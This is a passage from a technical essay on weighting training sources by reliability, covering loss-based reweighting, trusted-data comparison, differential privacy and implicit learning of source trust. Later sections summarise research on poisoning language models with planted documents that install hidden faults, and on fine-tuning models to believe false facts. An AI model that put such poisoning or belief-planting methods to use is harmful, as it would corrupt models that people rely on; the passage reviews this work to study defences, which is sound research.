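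The weighted average in the second step lets LAP detect sources with different amounts of error. At first, a source of pure noise raises the average so much that a source with 5% of its labels wrong looks normal. As the noisy source loses weight, the threshold falls and the source with 5% wrong labels stands out.

Capstick and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, into ten sources and completely corrupted four of them. They did the same with film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Co-teaching, one of the methods they compared with LAP, trains two networks, each picking out low-loss examples for the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on clean test data.

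| Data | Corruption in 4 of 10 sources | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | None | 67.9 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| Photographs | Random labels | 57.5 | 54.4 | 62.7 |
| Photographs | One label for a whole batch | 51.8 | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| Photographs | Images replaced by noise | 61.1 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Film reviews | None | 82.8 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| Film reviews | Shuffled words | 83.5 | 85.6 | 83.3 |
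| Film reviews | Random labels | 65.0 | 67.2 | 72.0 |

Random labels on the photographs lowered the score of ordinary training by about ten points, and LAP recovered half of that loss. LAP made no real difference on clean data or where the corruption did little harm, such as shuffling the words of a review, which leaves "good" and "bad" in the text. Co-teaching did better than LAP on the clean and shuffled reviews. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the original reviews contain some wrong labels spread evenly over the ten sources, so no source would stand out for LAP to act on.

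The review figures are averages of the best test accuracy in each of five runs. Using the best accuracy instead of the final one probably helps ordinary training more than LAP, since a model that memorises wrong labels gets worse towards the end of training. The seven-point gain with random labels is well above the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about three points for LAP.

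The photograph models used Adam, and each batch came from a single source. Batches from different sources alternated, so the source weights still changed each source's relative influence. When Capstick and colleagues mixed the sources within each batch, every method improved by about the same amount.

Most of these errors were artificial, but LAP also helped on a version of CIFAR-10 with real mistakes by human labellers. Even there, the researchers had to arrange the photographs so that some sources contained more mistakes than others. The method takes little computation. With ten sources, it stores only 250 past losses, whereas Co-teaching trains a second network.

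With LAP, the model still learns from a bad source. Every source begins with full weight, and if a source fails the test every time, its weights add up to about 200 however long training lasts. In plain gradient descent, that equals about 200 ordinary updates. In the photograph experiment, a source filled about 39 batches per pass through the data, so the model would learn as much from even the worst source as it would from about five passes at full weight. This is acceptable when the aim is better accuracy, because the harm comes mainly from late memorisation, but not when the aim is to leave the source's content out.

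### When high loss doesn't mean low quality

Capstick and colleagues assume that all their sources would supply the same kind of data if none made mistakes. They warn that apparent noise may come from minority groups instead of errors. Suppose most of a model's medical records come from large city hospitals, and one small clinic serves a community with different illnesses. The clinic's records will have a higher loss because the model has learned from few others like them. LAP then lowers the clinic's weight, so the model learns less about these patients, the loss stays high, and the clinic's counter keeps rising.

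The opposite mistake is likely with language models. A website can state falsehoods in clear, conventional prose that is easy to predict. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token article carry false claims, and the loss on each is 5 higher as a result, the article's average loss rises by only 0.05. That is easy to miss among the ordinary differences between news, poetry and computer code. LAP would give such a website full weight and might reduce the weight of the poetry.

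Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *QuaSR*, deal with this ambiguity by judging reliability separately from loss. They adapted a speech-recognition model to four languages of Vanuatu, using between one and fifteen hours of recordings for each. A high loss could mean that a sentence was difficult but worth learning, or that the recording was poor or the transcript wrong. They therefore scored each recording for how intelligible it was, how many irregularities its transcript had, and how well the two matched. They tried several combinations of these scores and set

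weight ∝ reliability × learnability

where learnability is high if an ordinary training run had a low loss on the recording. The weights average 1 within each language and stay fixed throughout training. A clear recording that the model can't yet learn gets a low weight, as does an easy one with a doubtful transcript. The share of words that the model got wrong fell by up to four percentage points, with the largest gains in the two languages that had the least data.

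These checks measure the quality of the recording and transcript, so a clearly recorded and accurately transcribed lie would pass them all. They apply to single recordings, which is useful when one source supplies both good and bad material, whereas LAP has to give all of a source's examples the same weight.

### Comparing each source with trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use a small dataset that the developer already trusts. For each outside source i, they estimate a discrepancy, d_i. This is the largest gap that any model under consideration shows between its average loss on the source and its average loss on the trusted data. If some model does well on one and badly on the other, the discrepancy is large. The weights then minimise

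Σ a_i · d_i + λ · √(Σ a_i² / n_i)

where n_i is the number of examples from source i, and the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples, because a model trained on few is unreliable. The developer sets the balance between them with λ.

Suppose a developer has 100 trusted examples, treated as a source with a discrepancy of zero, and 900 outside examples with a discrepancy of 0.05. With λ = 1, training only on the trusted data gives a total of 0.100, and merging all the data gives 0.077. The lowest total, 0.073, comes from putting about three quarters of the weight on the outside source, so each outside example counts about a third as much as a trusted one. If the outside source's discrepancy is 0.1 or more, the method gives it no weight.

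The formula comes from a proven limit on how much worse the resulting model can be than the best available one on data like the trusted set. Konstantinov and Lampert found that their method worked better than training on all the data or only on the trusted data, for every kind and amount of corruption they tested.

Here the weights do depend on what the developer trusts, but only for subjects the trusted dataset covers. If it contains no medicine, the method can't detect that a source gives bad medical advice. The method also reduces the weight of irrelevant sources, because they differ from the trusted data just as corrupted ones do. The discrepancy becomes less informative for very flexible models. A large network might memorise one dataset and fail on the other even when both come from the same distribution, which would make every source look equally bad.

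The sources can keep their data to themselves for this. If the developer can share the trusted set, each source can compute its own discrepancy and report the result. A dishonest source could report a false number, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the calculation on secure hardware that guarantees the result is correct. If the trusted set has to stay private, the developer can send candidate models to each source and receive only gradients.

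This resembles federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train on their own data and send updates to a central server. The server combines the updates and can give each participant a different weight:

new parameters = old parameters + Σ a_i · (update from participant i)

If the server simply adds the weighted updates, Adam can't cancel the weights, because each participant's optimiser has already done its division.

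Capstick and colleagues compared LAP with ARFL, a federated method that weights each participant by comparing its loss with the average loss of the best participants. On the corrupted photographs where a whole batch shared one label, ARFL scored 59.2%, against 51.8% for ordinary training. The two scored about the same with random labels, but on clean data ARFL scored 61.3%, against 67.9% for ordinary training. The weights may not be the cause of ARFL's lower score on clean data, since ARFL also trains each participant separately for a full pass before combining the results. Both LAP and ARFL rely on loss, so ARFL can also wrongly give less weight to unusual but accurate data.

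### Weights in language-model pretraining

Developers of language models usually account for a source's trustworthiness before training, when they choose the data. *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as scoring documents, discarding the worst and training equally on the rest. The paper's own method also uses the scores to order the documents for training. Developers also choose how much of each kind of text to include, often sampling high-quality material such as academic papers more heavily. Some recent methods weight the losses, but they base the weights on what helps the model learn rather than on how trusted the source is.

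Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *ToReMi*, give every topic in the training data a weight and revise the weights every 100 steps. During the first 4,000 steps, a topic whose loss is above the average gains weight, because the model still has much to learn from it. After that, such a topic loses weight, because a loss that is still high by then may be a sign of noise. Take a topic whose loss stays 0.5 above the average. At the default settings its weight rises by 0.5 each time, from 1 to the upper limit of 5, and in the second phase it falls by 0.5 each time until it reaches the lower limit of 0.1. (As printed, the formula for the second phase also lowers the weight of easy topics, contrary to the description, which is presumably a slip in the sign.)

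To test the method, Zhu and colleagues scrambled the letters in all the documents about technology. ToReMi then scored 1.9% higher on average than ordinary training on a set of language tests. Without the scrambling, the results were mixed, with ordinary training doing better on some tasks. The model had only 124 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies use. ToReMi responds to a high loss first by raising a topic's weight and later by lowering it, which shows that a high loss has little to do with trust.

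LARE, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues, tracks a running average of the loss in each subject area and sets

weight ∝ 1 / √(average loss)

scaled so that the weights average 1 over the training data. This is the same inverse square root that FINCH uses for the learning rate as a whole. The reasoning behind LARE is that gradients from an area with a high loss tend to be noisier, and a smaller weight offsets the noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove this relationship for a simple classifier and treat it as a guide for language models.

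One test of LARE used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. With equal weights, the model scored 31.4% on MMLU and 27.7% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. With LARE, it scored 32.2% on MMLU and 39.8% on GSM8K. In a longer run that also included computer code, LARE raised the GSM8K score from 29.7% to 46.8%. Each result comes from a single run, but gains of 12 and 17 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

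These experiments also help answer the practical question about Adam. The first used a mixture of Muon and a version of Adam, both of which rescale the gradients. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a weight is not exactly a separate learning rate under such optimisers. The relative weights still had a large effect on what the model learned.

The researchers also could not always get the same result by changing the mixture. When they kept the seven-to-one ratio and gave mathematics twice the weight of general knowledge, both scores rose. When they instead trained on more mathematics, GSM8K improved further in the most extreme case, where half the data was mathematics, but the two scores did not improve together. They also proved that, in a simple model with two unrelated subjects, no mixture trained at a single learning rate can match or beat the best separate rates on both subjects.

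LARE gave mathematics 2.3 times the weight of general knowledge on average, though nobody had decided that general knowledge was less trustworthy. The ratio implies that the loss on general knowledge was about five times as high as the loss on mathematics. If a developer applied the same rule to websites, a repetitive site full of false claims could get more weight than a careful but difficult one.

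### An established method under other names

Source weighting is an established way to learn from data of uneven quality, but researchers don't usually count it as unlearning. None of the recent surveys of unlearning has a category for it:

- Qiu and colleagues, who reviewed more than 180 papers, sort methods by whether they act during training, after it, or while the model is in use. The first group consists mainly of SISA and methods derived from it. Where they mention weights, the weights apply to words in the forget set.
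- Ren and colleagues have only removal and suppression, and both assume that the model has already learned the information.
- Lizzo and Heck trace the field back to SISA, to estimates of a single example's influence, and to differential privacy. The last of these comes closest to source weighting, but its limit on each record's influence is the same for reliable and unreliable sources.
- *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) covers 187 works on preventing memorisation as well as removing it. Its prevention methods make small changes to images or other data before publication, so that models learn little from them. Here the person who publishes the data acts against a developer who may use it without permission.
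- Xu and colleagues, whose review runs to August 2026, include "corrective" removal of biased or mislabelled data. They treat research on noisy labels as adjacent to language-model unlearning, not as evidence that it works.

This is more than an oversight, because a source weight limits learning instead of removing what a model has learned, and it might also fail to prevent memorisation. A reader who wants to find the research has to look in other fields:

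| Field | Usual name | What sets the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Sensor fusion | The known error of each instrument |
| Learning from noisy data | Sample selection or reweighting | The loss on each example or source |
| Learning from several sources | Robust learning, domain adaptation | The difference from trusted data |
| Federated learning | Auto-weighted or robust learning | The loss of each participant |
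| Language-model pretraining | Domain reweighting, loss reweighting | The loss in each topic or subject area |
| Speech recognition | Quality-aware reweighting | Checks on the data, combined with loss |

Only the engineers in this table start with measured reliabilities. If one thermometer has a typical error of 1 degree and another of 2 degrees, the best combined estimate weights each reading in proportion to one over the square of its error. This gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so readings of 20 and 25 degrees combine to 21. Capstick and colleagues point out that sensor fusion differs from their problem, where the sources' reliability is unknown and each source supplies different examples instead of measuring the same thing.

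A developer who gives an encyclopedia a weight of 1 and a forum a weight of 0.2 is using the engineers' approach without their measurements. Nobody has a single error figure for a website, because it may be accurate about football and wrong about vaccines. Weighted updates are well established, and so is estimating the weights from loss or a trusted dataset. There is much less evidence for weights that a person sets by a source's reputation, especially in pretraining language models, where developers more often use such judgements to decide what to leave out.

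## Does learning slowly from a source keep its content out?

A low source weight makes each update smaller but doesn't change where the updates lead. Take the one-parameter model again, with half the squared error as its loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose a source keeps repeating one claim. Each exposure removes a fixed share of the model's remaining error on that claim, so after n exposures at a source weight of a, the share left is

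(1 − 0.1 × a)ⁿ

| Exposures | Error left at weight 1 | Error left at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 500 | practically none | 0.7% |

At a tenth of the weight, the model still learns the claim, but needs about ten times as many exposures. Reducing the weight towards zero helps only if it falls soon enough. The weights that Capstick and colleagues give to the worst possible source add up to about 200 full updates, and in this example the model would learn the claim almost completely from that many.

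### When sources disagree

Now suppose a trusted source gives the answer 1 with a weight of 1, and a distrusted source gives the answer 0 with a weight of 0.1. The model minimises

½(w − 1)² + 0.1 × ½w²

which is lowest at w = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With equal weights it would settle at 0.5, so the low weight has largely resolved the disagreement in favour of the trusted source. But if the distrusted claim appears on ten pages for every trusted page, the answer is 0.5 again.

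If only the distrusted source mentions the subject, the first term disappears. The remaining term is lowest at exactly that source's answer, whether the weight is 1, 0.1 or 0.001.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a general formula for the case of conflict. If bad data make up a small share ε of the training data, the best parameters move by about

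−ε · H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient on the bad data minus the gradient on the clean data, measured at the best parameters for the clean data, and H is the curvature of the clean loss there. In the example, ε is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, while g and H are both 1, so the answer moves from 1 to 0.91. Where the clean data barely constrain a parameter, H is small and the same share of bad data moves that parameter much further. The proof requires the clean data to constrain every parameter at least a little, which rules out a parameter that only the distrusted source affects.

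The same theory predicts that the harm to a model's general quality grows with the square of ε, so a tenth of the bad data would do a hundredth of the harm. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the harm did grow as a power of ε, but the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training length. Lowering a bad source's weight should therefore protect general quality, though the simple formula can't predict by how much.

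Random errors are the easiest kind for clean data to outweigh, because they conflict with one another as well as with the clean data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, treat them as a loss of data. If a fraction r of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, the dataset is worth about as much as a clean one (1 − 2r)² times its size. With 10% of the labels flipped, 1,000 examples are worth about 640 clean ones. A false claim that a source repeats consistently doesn't average out in this way.

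### How weights fade in deep networks

A large network can often fit all its training data, including examples that seem to conflict, so it may not have to compromise between sources as the single parameter did. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how weighting training examples affects such a network. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other.

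Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones in this respect. On an average test photograph, 82% of the 17 models with different weights gave the same answer. Among models that differed only in their random seed, the figure was 78%. (The first figure is based on majority votes over nine seeds, which evens out some chance differences.)

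The weights also made little difference after Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. Leaving out some of the photographs of one class did have a lasting effect on the network's answers, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't cancel it. A network that trains for long enough can still learn an example with a small weight, unlike one that was left out of training.

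A classifier with a single score, s, shows how the weights lose their effect. The classifier gives the right answer a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and each step raises s by the learning rate times the weight times 1 − p. Starting from p = 50% with a learning rate of 0.1, the probabilities are roughly:

| Steps | Weight 1 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

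The score keeps growing at either weight, though ever more slowly. With the lower weight, it eventually trails by a constant ln 10, or about 2.3. That gap matters when the scores are around 2 but hardly matters when they are around 20.

A penalty on large parameters, known as L2 regularisation, can preserve some of the effect because it opposes claims that no other source contradicts. In the one-parameter model, adding a penalty of ½λw² to a claim c with weight a moves the best answer from c to

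c × a / (a + λ)

With a penalty strength of λ = 0.01, the model learns 99% of the claim at a weight of 1, 91% at 0.1 and 50% at 0.01. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty preserved part of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They were uneasy about relying on the penalty, because the effect of a weight then depends on a second setting that developers choose for other reasons. The penalty also reduces what the model learns from trusted sources, though by less.

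Later work supports the main finding. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory of why the weights' effect fades once a model can separate its training examples. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also finds that L2 regularisation preserves some of the effect but dropout doesn't. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), earlier studies found that weights affect larger models less, and that the preference can survive if the developer adjusts the scores inside the loss instead of multiplying the loss by a weight.

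Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied how loss weights can still be useful. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two kinds and only 10 each of the others. With equal weights, the network didn't learn to tell the two rare kinds apart until step 183. With extra weight on the rare kinds, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weights change how long each distinction takes to learn but not the solution that training eventually reaches.

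All these experiments weighted classes rather than sources, and most of the networks made many passes over a small dataset. Developers often stop training much earlier. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases, the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, whereas three or four are usual. In pretraining, a model may process a document only once or twice and never comes close to fitting all its data, which is probably why weights on subject areas had such large effects in the experiments with LARE.

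### Repetition in language models

Whether a low weight keeps a claim out of a language model therefore depends heavily on how often the claim appears in the training data. *VaultGemma* (2025), a report by a team at Google, gives an idea of how often documents are usually repeated. In its training mixture, a document could appear up to seven times, but those from most sources appeared fewer than three times. One claim can still appear on thousands of different pages.

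*FictionalQA* (2025) reviews the research on repetition and memorisation. The best-supported finding is that the more often a text appears in training, the more of it people can extract from the model. Larger models memorise more, and after fewer repetitions. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation and often improves the model.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) measured extraction from models trained on a corpus with repeated book excerpts. In models trained to predict text from left to right, extraction grew with the logarithm of the number of repetitions and then levelled off. The study didn't vary the weight given to a text in training, but if a weight of 0.1 acts like a tenth of the repetitions, it would reduce extraction by the same amount for a text repeated 1,000 times as for one repeated 100 times. For a text repeated so often that extraction had already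 levelled off, it might make no difference.

A lower learning rate may even encourage memorisation. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared schedules that begin to lower the rate at different points in training. The earlier the rate began to fall, the fewer times high-quality data could be repeated before the model's loss on new text rose. A constant rate allowed the most repetitions. One possible explanation is that a high rate makes training noisier, which keeps the model from closely fitting the details of repeated examples. The experiment changed the rate for all the data and measured loss on new text rather than memorisation, so it is only a reason not to assume that a model trained at a lower rate always retains less.

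### Documents planted by an attacker

Data poisoning is a severe test of source weighting, because an attacker can plant material on a subject that no trusted source covers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data.

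Models of every size acquired a hidden fault from 250 planted documents, but none did from 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. The number of planted documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data.

One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the extra clean text. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models of a fixed size on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and the number of planted examples needed changed little. The one-parameter model suggests another reason, that clean text on other subjects doesn't counteract the planted material.

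Training directly against the unwanted behaviour had a much larger effect. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had acquired a hidden fault during fine-tuning, even though at least 98% of the 10,000 examples were clean. Further training on about 100 examples of the correct behaviour made the fault appear less than 30% of the time. Unrelated clean text can also gradually remove such a fault, but it took far more examples. In a separate experiment with a Llama model, the fault had nearly disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

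Souly and colleagues came closest to testing smaller updates when they varied the learning rate while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples. When they cut the rate to a sixteenth, the number of planted examples needed for the fault to appear more than 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90. Slower learning therefore helped, but much less than the one-parameter example would suggest, since a proportional increase would have raised the number to 320.

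Very small updates can keep a model from learning material that appears only a few times. In another experiment, the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, and planted examples that appeared only at the end had little effect. But a developer can't assume that an attacker will plant only a few documents.

Both experiments changed the learning rate for every example, trusted or not. If one source had a low weight, the model would still learn from the others at the full rate, and an optimiser such as Adam could cancel part of the weight's effect. There seems to be no published test of trust-based source weights against planted documents in a language model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists related defences that select reliable examples or reduce the effect of poisoned ones during training.

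### Removing poison afterwards

If low weights only delay the learning of planted material, a developer might try to remove it later. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on several kinds of poison, and no method removed every kind, even though each had a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. The tests used an image classifier and GPT-2, an early language model.

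Training further on clean data worked well against poison that lowers overall accuracy. Poisoning 2.5% of the photographs had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and further training raised it to 86.7%, compared with about 89% for a retrained model. Further training usually failed when the poison affected only particular inputs, even though overall accuracy stayed high.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poisoned examples are hard to undo. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones do, so reversing the change takes more steps. They also move the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so gradients from clean data don't reverse the change. Experiments with simpler linear models supported both explanations. The second reason should also apply during the original training, since trusted data can't correct changes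 in directions that they hardly affect.

In another test, the researchers added harmless random noise to some training examples and recorded the patterns. After running the unlearning methods, they checked whether the model's gradients still matched those patterns. Most of the methods had looked successful on a standard membership-inference test, but this test found traces of the deleted examples in every case.

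*MUBox* (2025), a later evaluation, likewise finds that success varies a great deal with the type of poison and the setting. Developers also have to find the poisoned examples first. In an experiment in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 1% of the training data had been manipulated, and even retraining from scratch failed to remove the harm when the developer had identified only 80% of the manipulated examples. A partial list can sometimes be enough, since one unlearning method removed a particular kind of poison with only 10% of the examples identified. Source weighting has an advantage here because the developer has to distrust the right source but doesn't have to find each bad document in it.

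### Small updates with a guarantee

One way of limiting updates does come with a proof. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, C, shorten it to C. Engineers call this clipping.
3. Add the gradients together, and add random noise to the total for every parameter.
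4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters as usual.

With B examples in the batch, the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC · z)

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the amount of noise. One example can change the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Adding up what an observer could learn from all the steps gives the ε and δ of differential privacy.

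This guarantee doesn't depend on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate halves both an example's effect and the noise that masks it, so an observer can detect the example just as easily. Giving a source a low weight adds no noise to mask its examples, and nothing limits how much the source's updates can add up to over a long run.

Google's VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters, trained from the start with DP-SGD. Its ε is at most 2, so including or omitting one training sequence can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, leaving aside a tiny δ. This limit is fairly loose, but the model did better in practice. The VaultGemma team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences. All the earlier and later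 Gemma models they tested, which lacked this protection, had memorised some text.

This kind of training takes a lot of computation because it needs very large batches to outweigh the noise. VaultGemma's σ was about 0.61. Across a billion parameters, the noise in one step has a total length of about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 19,000 times C. With 1,000 sequences in a batch, the clipped gradients could add up to at most 1,000 times C, so the noise would be at least 19 times as large. The team therefore used batches of about 518,000 sequences.

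Even so, the model performed much worse than Gemma 3, which is about the same size. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with GPT-2 from 2019 for comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

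The first two models differ in training recipe as well as privacy, since Gemma 3's recipe is newer. The large drop in trivia is still expected, because a rare fact may appear in only a few sequences and DP-SGD limits what the model can learn from each of them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds that VaultGemma also states more false facts than every other Gemma model tested, with a gap of up to 10.9 percentage points on scientific and AI topics.

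VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, so it weakens when a passage is repeated or a source fills many sequences. If a passage appears seven times, the limit on ε rises from 2 to 14, which allows an outcome to be about 1.2 million times more likely than it would be without the passage. If a website fills 250 sequences, the limit rises to 500, which gives no useful protection. To cover the whole website, a developer would have to clip its combined contribution and add enough noise to hide it, and that noise would also obscure much of what the model could learn from trusted sources.

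## Can a model learn by itself which sources to trust?

With source weighting, a developer decides how much each source may change the model. A language model can also learn such a preference from its training data. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) trained a model on statements from two artificial sources, one reliable and one not. In further training, the model made more use of new statements that seemed to come from the reliable source, although the learning rate was the same for both. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learns something about how to learn, even though nobody designed the training to teach it that.

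### Two random tags

The experiment gives each of 4,000 famous people a meaningless alias. A definition connects the alias with the person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that represents the source. Other training examples ask questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did (the answer is "Queen"). Definitions and questions never appear in the same example, so a definition helps only if the model has stored it in its parameters.

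Training has two stages:

1. The model trains on definitions and questions about the same aliases. Definitions with the first tag always agree with the answers. Definitions with the second tag never do, so if one of them equates "abc" with Socrates, the answers about "abc" are false of Socrates.
2. The model trains on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Both tags appear, and this time all the definitions are correct.

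The researchers then asked about the new aliases. Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tag was the only clue to reliability in the second stage. Each of the 20 runs used new random strings, so the model can't have known their meaning beforehand.

As a control, some aliases in the first stage had questions but no definitions. Compared with these, the model did better on aliases with reliable definitions and slightly worse on aliases with unreliable ones. So it had also absorbed some of the false definitions, even though they conflicted with the answers in its training data. Another control measured guessing with aliases the model had never seen. The model scored above zero on these because some questions, such as those about gender, have few possible answers.

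Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences small but significant. The gap between the two tags was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. But on that test the model did even better with a third tag, which it had not seen in the first stage, and they can't explain why a new tag would do better than one that had always been reliable. When the model trained on everything in a single stage, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

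During training, the loss on the definitions was nearly the same for both tags. The model had learned to predict the unreliable definitions about as well as the reliable ones, and the only difference was how much it used each kind to answer questions. A model retrained without the unreliable source would not have learned to predict that source's definitions.

### What makes the effect stronger

Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. The growth may partly reflect larger models' greater general knowledge, since a model can't use a definition of "xyz" as Cleopatra unless it knows who Cleopatra was. The effect also appeared in Llama 2, in the larger GPT-Neo models, and in an image classifier trained on handwritten digits. A small language model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version, so the effect doesn't depend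 on earlier pretraining. T5, a language model with a different design, showed the effect in one two-stage test but not in another.

The effect was stronger with smaller batches and almost disappeared when a single batch held nearly the whole dataset. But larger batches also made the model worse at every kind of question, so the loss of the effect may be part of a general failure to learn.

The researchers also varied how well each tag predicted reliability. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When it was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. A model could therefore accept the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always accurate, and an attacker could build up a good record before planting a lie.

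"Reliable" here means useful for predicting other training text, not necessarily true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misconceptions or conspiracy theories could support one another in the data, making their sources look reliable.

The effect also depended on word order, appearing consistently only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the alias came after the name, the model mostly failed to learn the connection in the direction the questions required. Natural text puts names and facts in many different orders, so the effect could be weaker there.

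### How one learning rate can have two effects

To a first approximation, a plain gradient step on a definition changes the loss on a related question by

change in question loss ≈ −η · ‖g_d‖ · ‖g_q‖ · cos θ

where g_d and g_q are the gradients of the definition and the question, and θ is the angle between them. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1. If cos θ is 0.3, the step lowers the question's loss by 0.03, and if cos θ is 0.1, by only 0.01. The first definition then teaches the model three times as much about the question, at the same learning rate.

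Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the first stage creates a difference of this kind. They measured the angles between gradients after that stage, using aliases the model had not yet trained on. The gradients of definitions and questions pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, and the gradients were also longer. This explanation fits the results on batch size, because earlier work suggests that training with small batches favours parameters where the gradients of different examples agree. This tendency has not been proven to produce the alignment here.

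Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition slightly differently and has learned to retrieve those with the reliable tag more often. If so, its activations while it answers a question might show which tag the definition had. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the tag from the activations, but with the usual word order the classifiers did no better than chance. This weakens the retrieval explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a simple classifier can miss information that is stored in a more complicated way.

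Even if the tags came to mean "is" and "isn't", that wouldn't explain why a training step should have a different effect on later, separate questions. When the researchers used the actual words "is" and "isn't" as tags, the "is" statements helped the model to name the person but not to answer questions about that person's life. In a July 2024 post with the same title, Krasheninnikov still lists as an open question how to distinguish implicit meta-learning from more ordinary kinds of generalisation.

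Which explanation is correct matters to someone who wants to remove a claim from a model. If the model only avoids retrieving the claim, a different prompt might bring it out. If the gradients explain the effect, the model has formed fewer connections between the claim and the rest of what it learned, but it has still learned to predict the claim itself.

### Evidence from more realistic text

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets and called testing on real training data an important next step. Nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reinterprets their result as inference, in which the model judges a source's reliability by what best explains the training data. It also credits a 2023 study with the same finding.

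In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 realistic generated documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model then often treated the claim much like knowledge from its original training and defended it when challenged, although claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were more fragile. These results don't contradict the tag experiments, because the documents had no tag with a track record. But they suggest that a model may not reject a plausible falsehood that a disreputable website repeats thousands of times, unless something in the training data marks the website as unreliable.

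Developers can train a model to be strongly influenced by a label. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document came after a statement of its fact inside a "facts" label. Some of the training documents had true facts in the label, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the label as a sign of falsehood. When the researchers then put new false facts inside the label in the prompt, the model treated them as its own knowledge on 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% before training. Because the fact stays in the prompt, the result concerns how a model uses a labelled statement rather than how strongly it stores one.

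*The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that language models without such training are poor at ignoring untrustworthy sources, even when the sources are in the prompt. It suggests that training on documents labelled with their origin might help.

### Putting the source in front of the document

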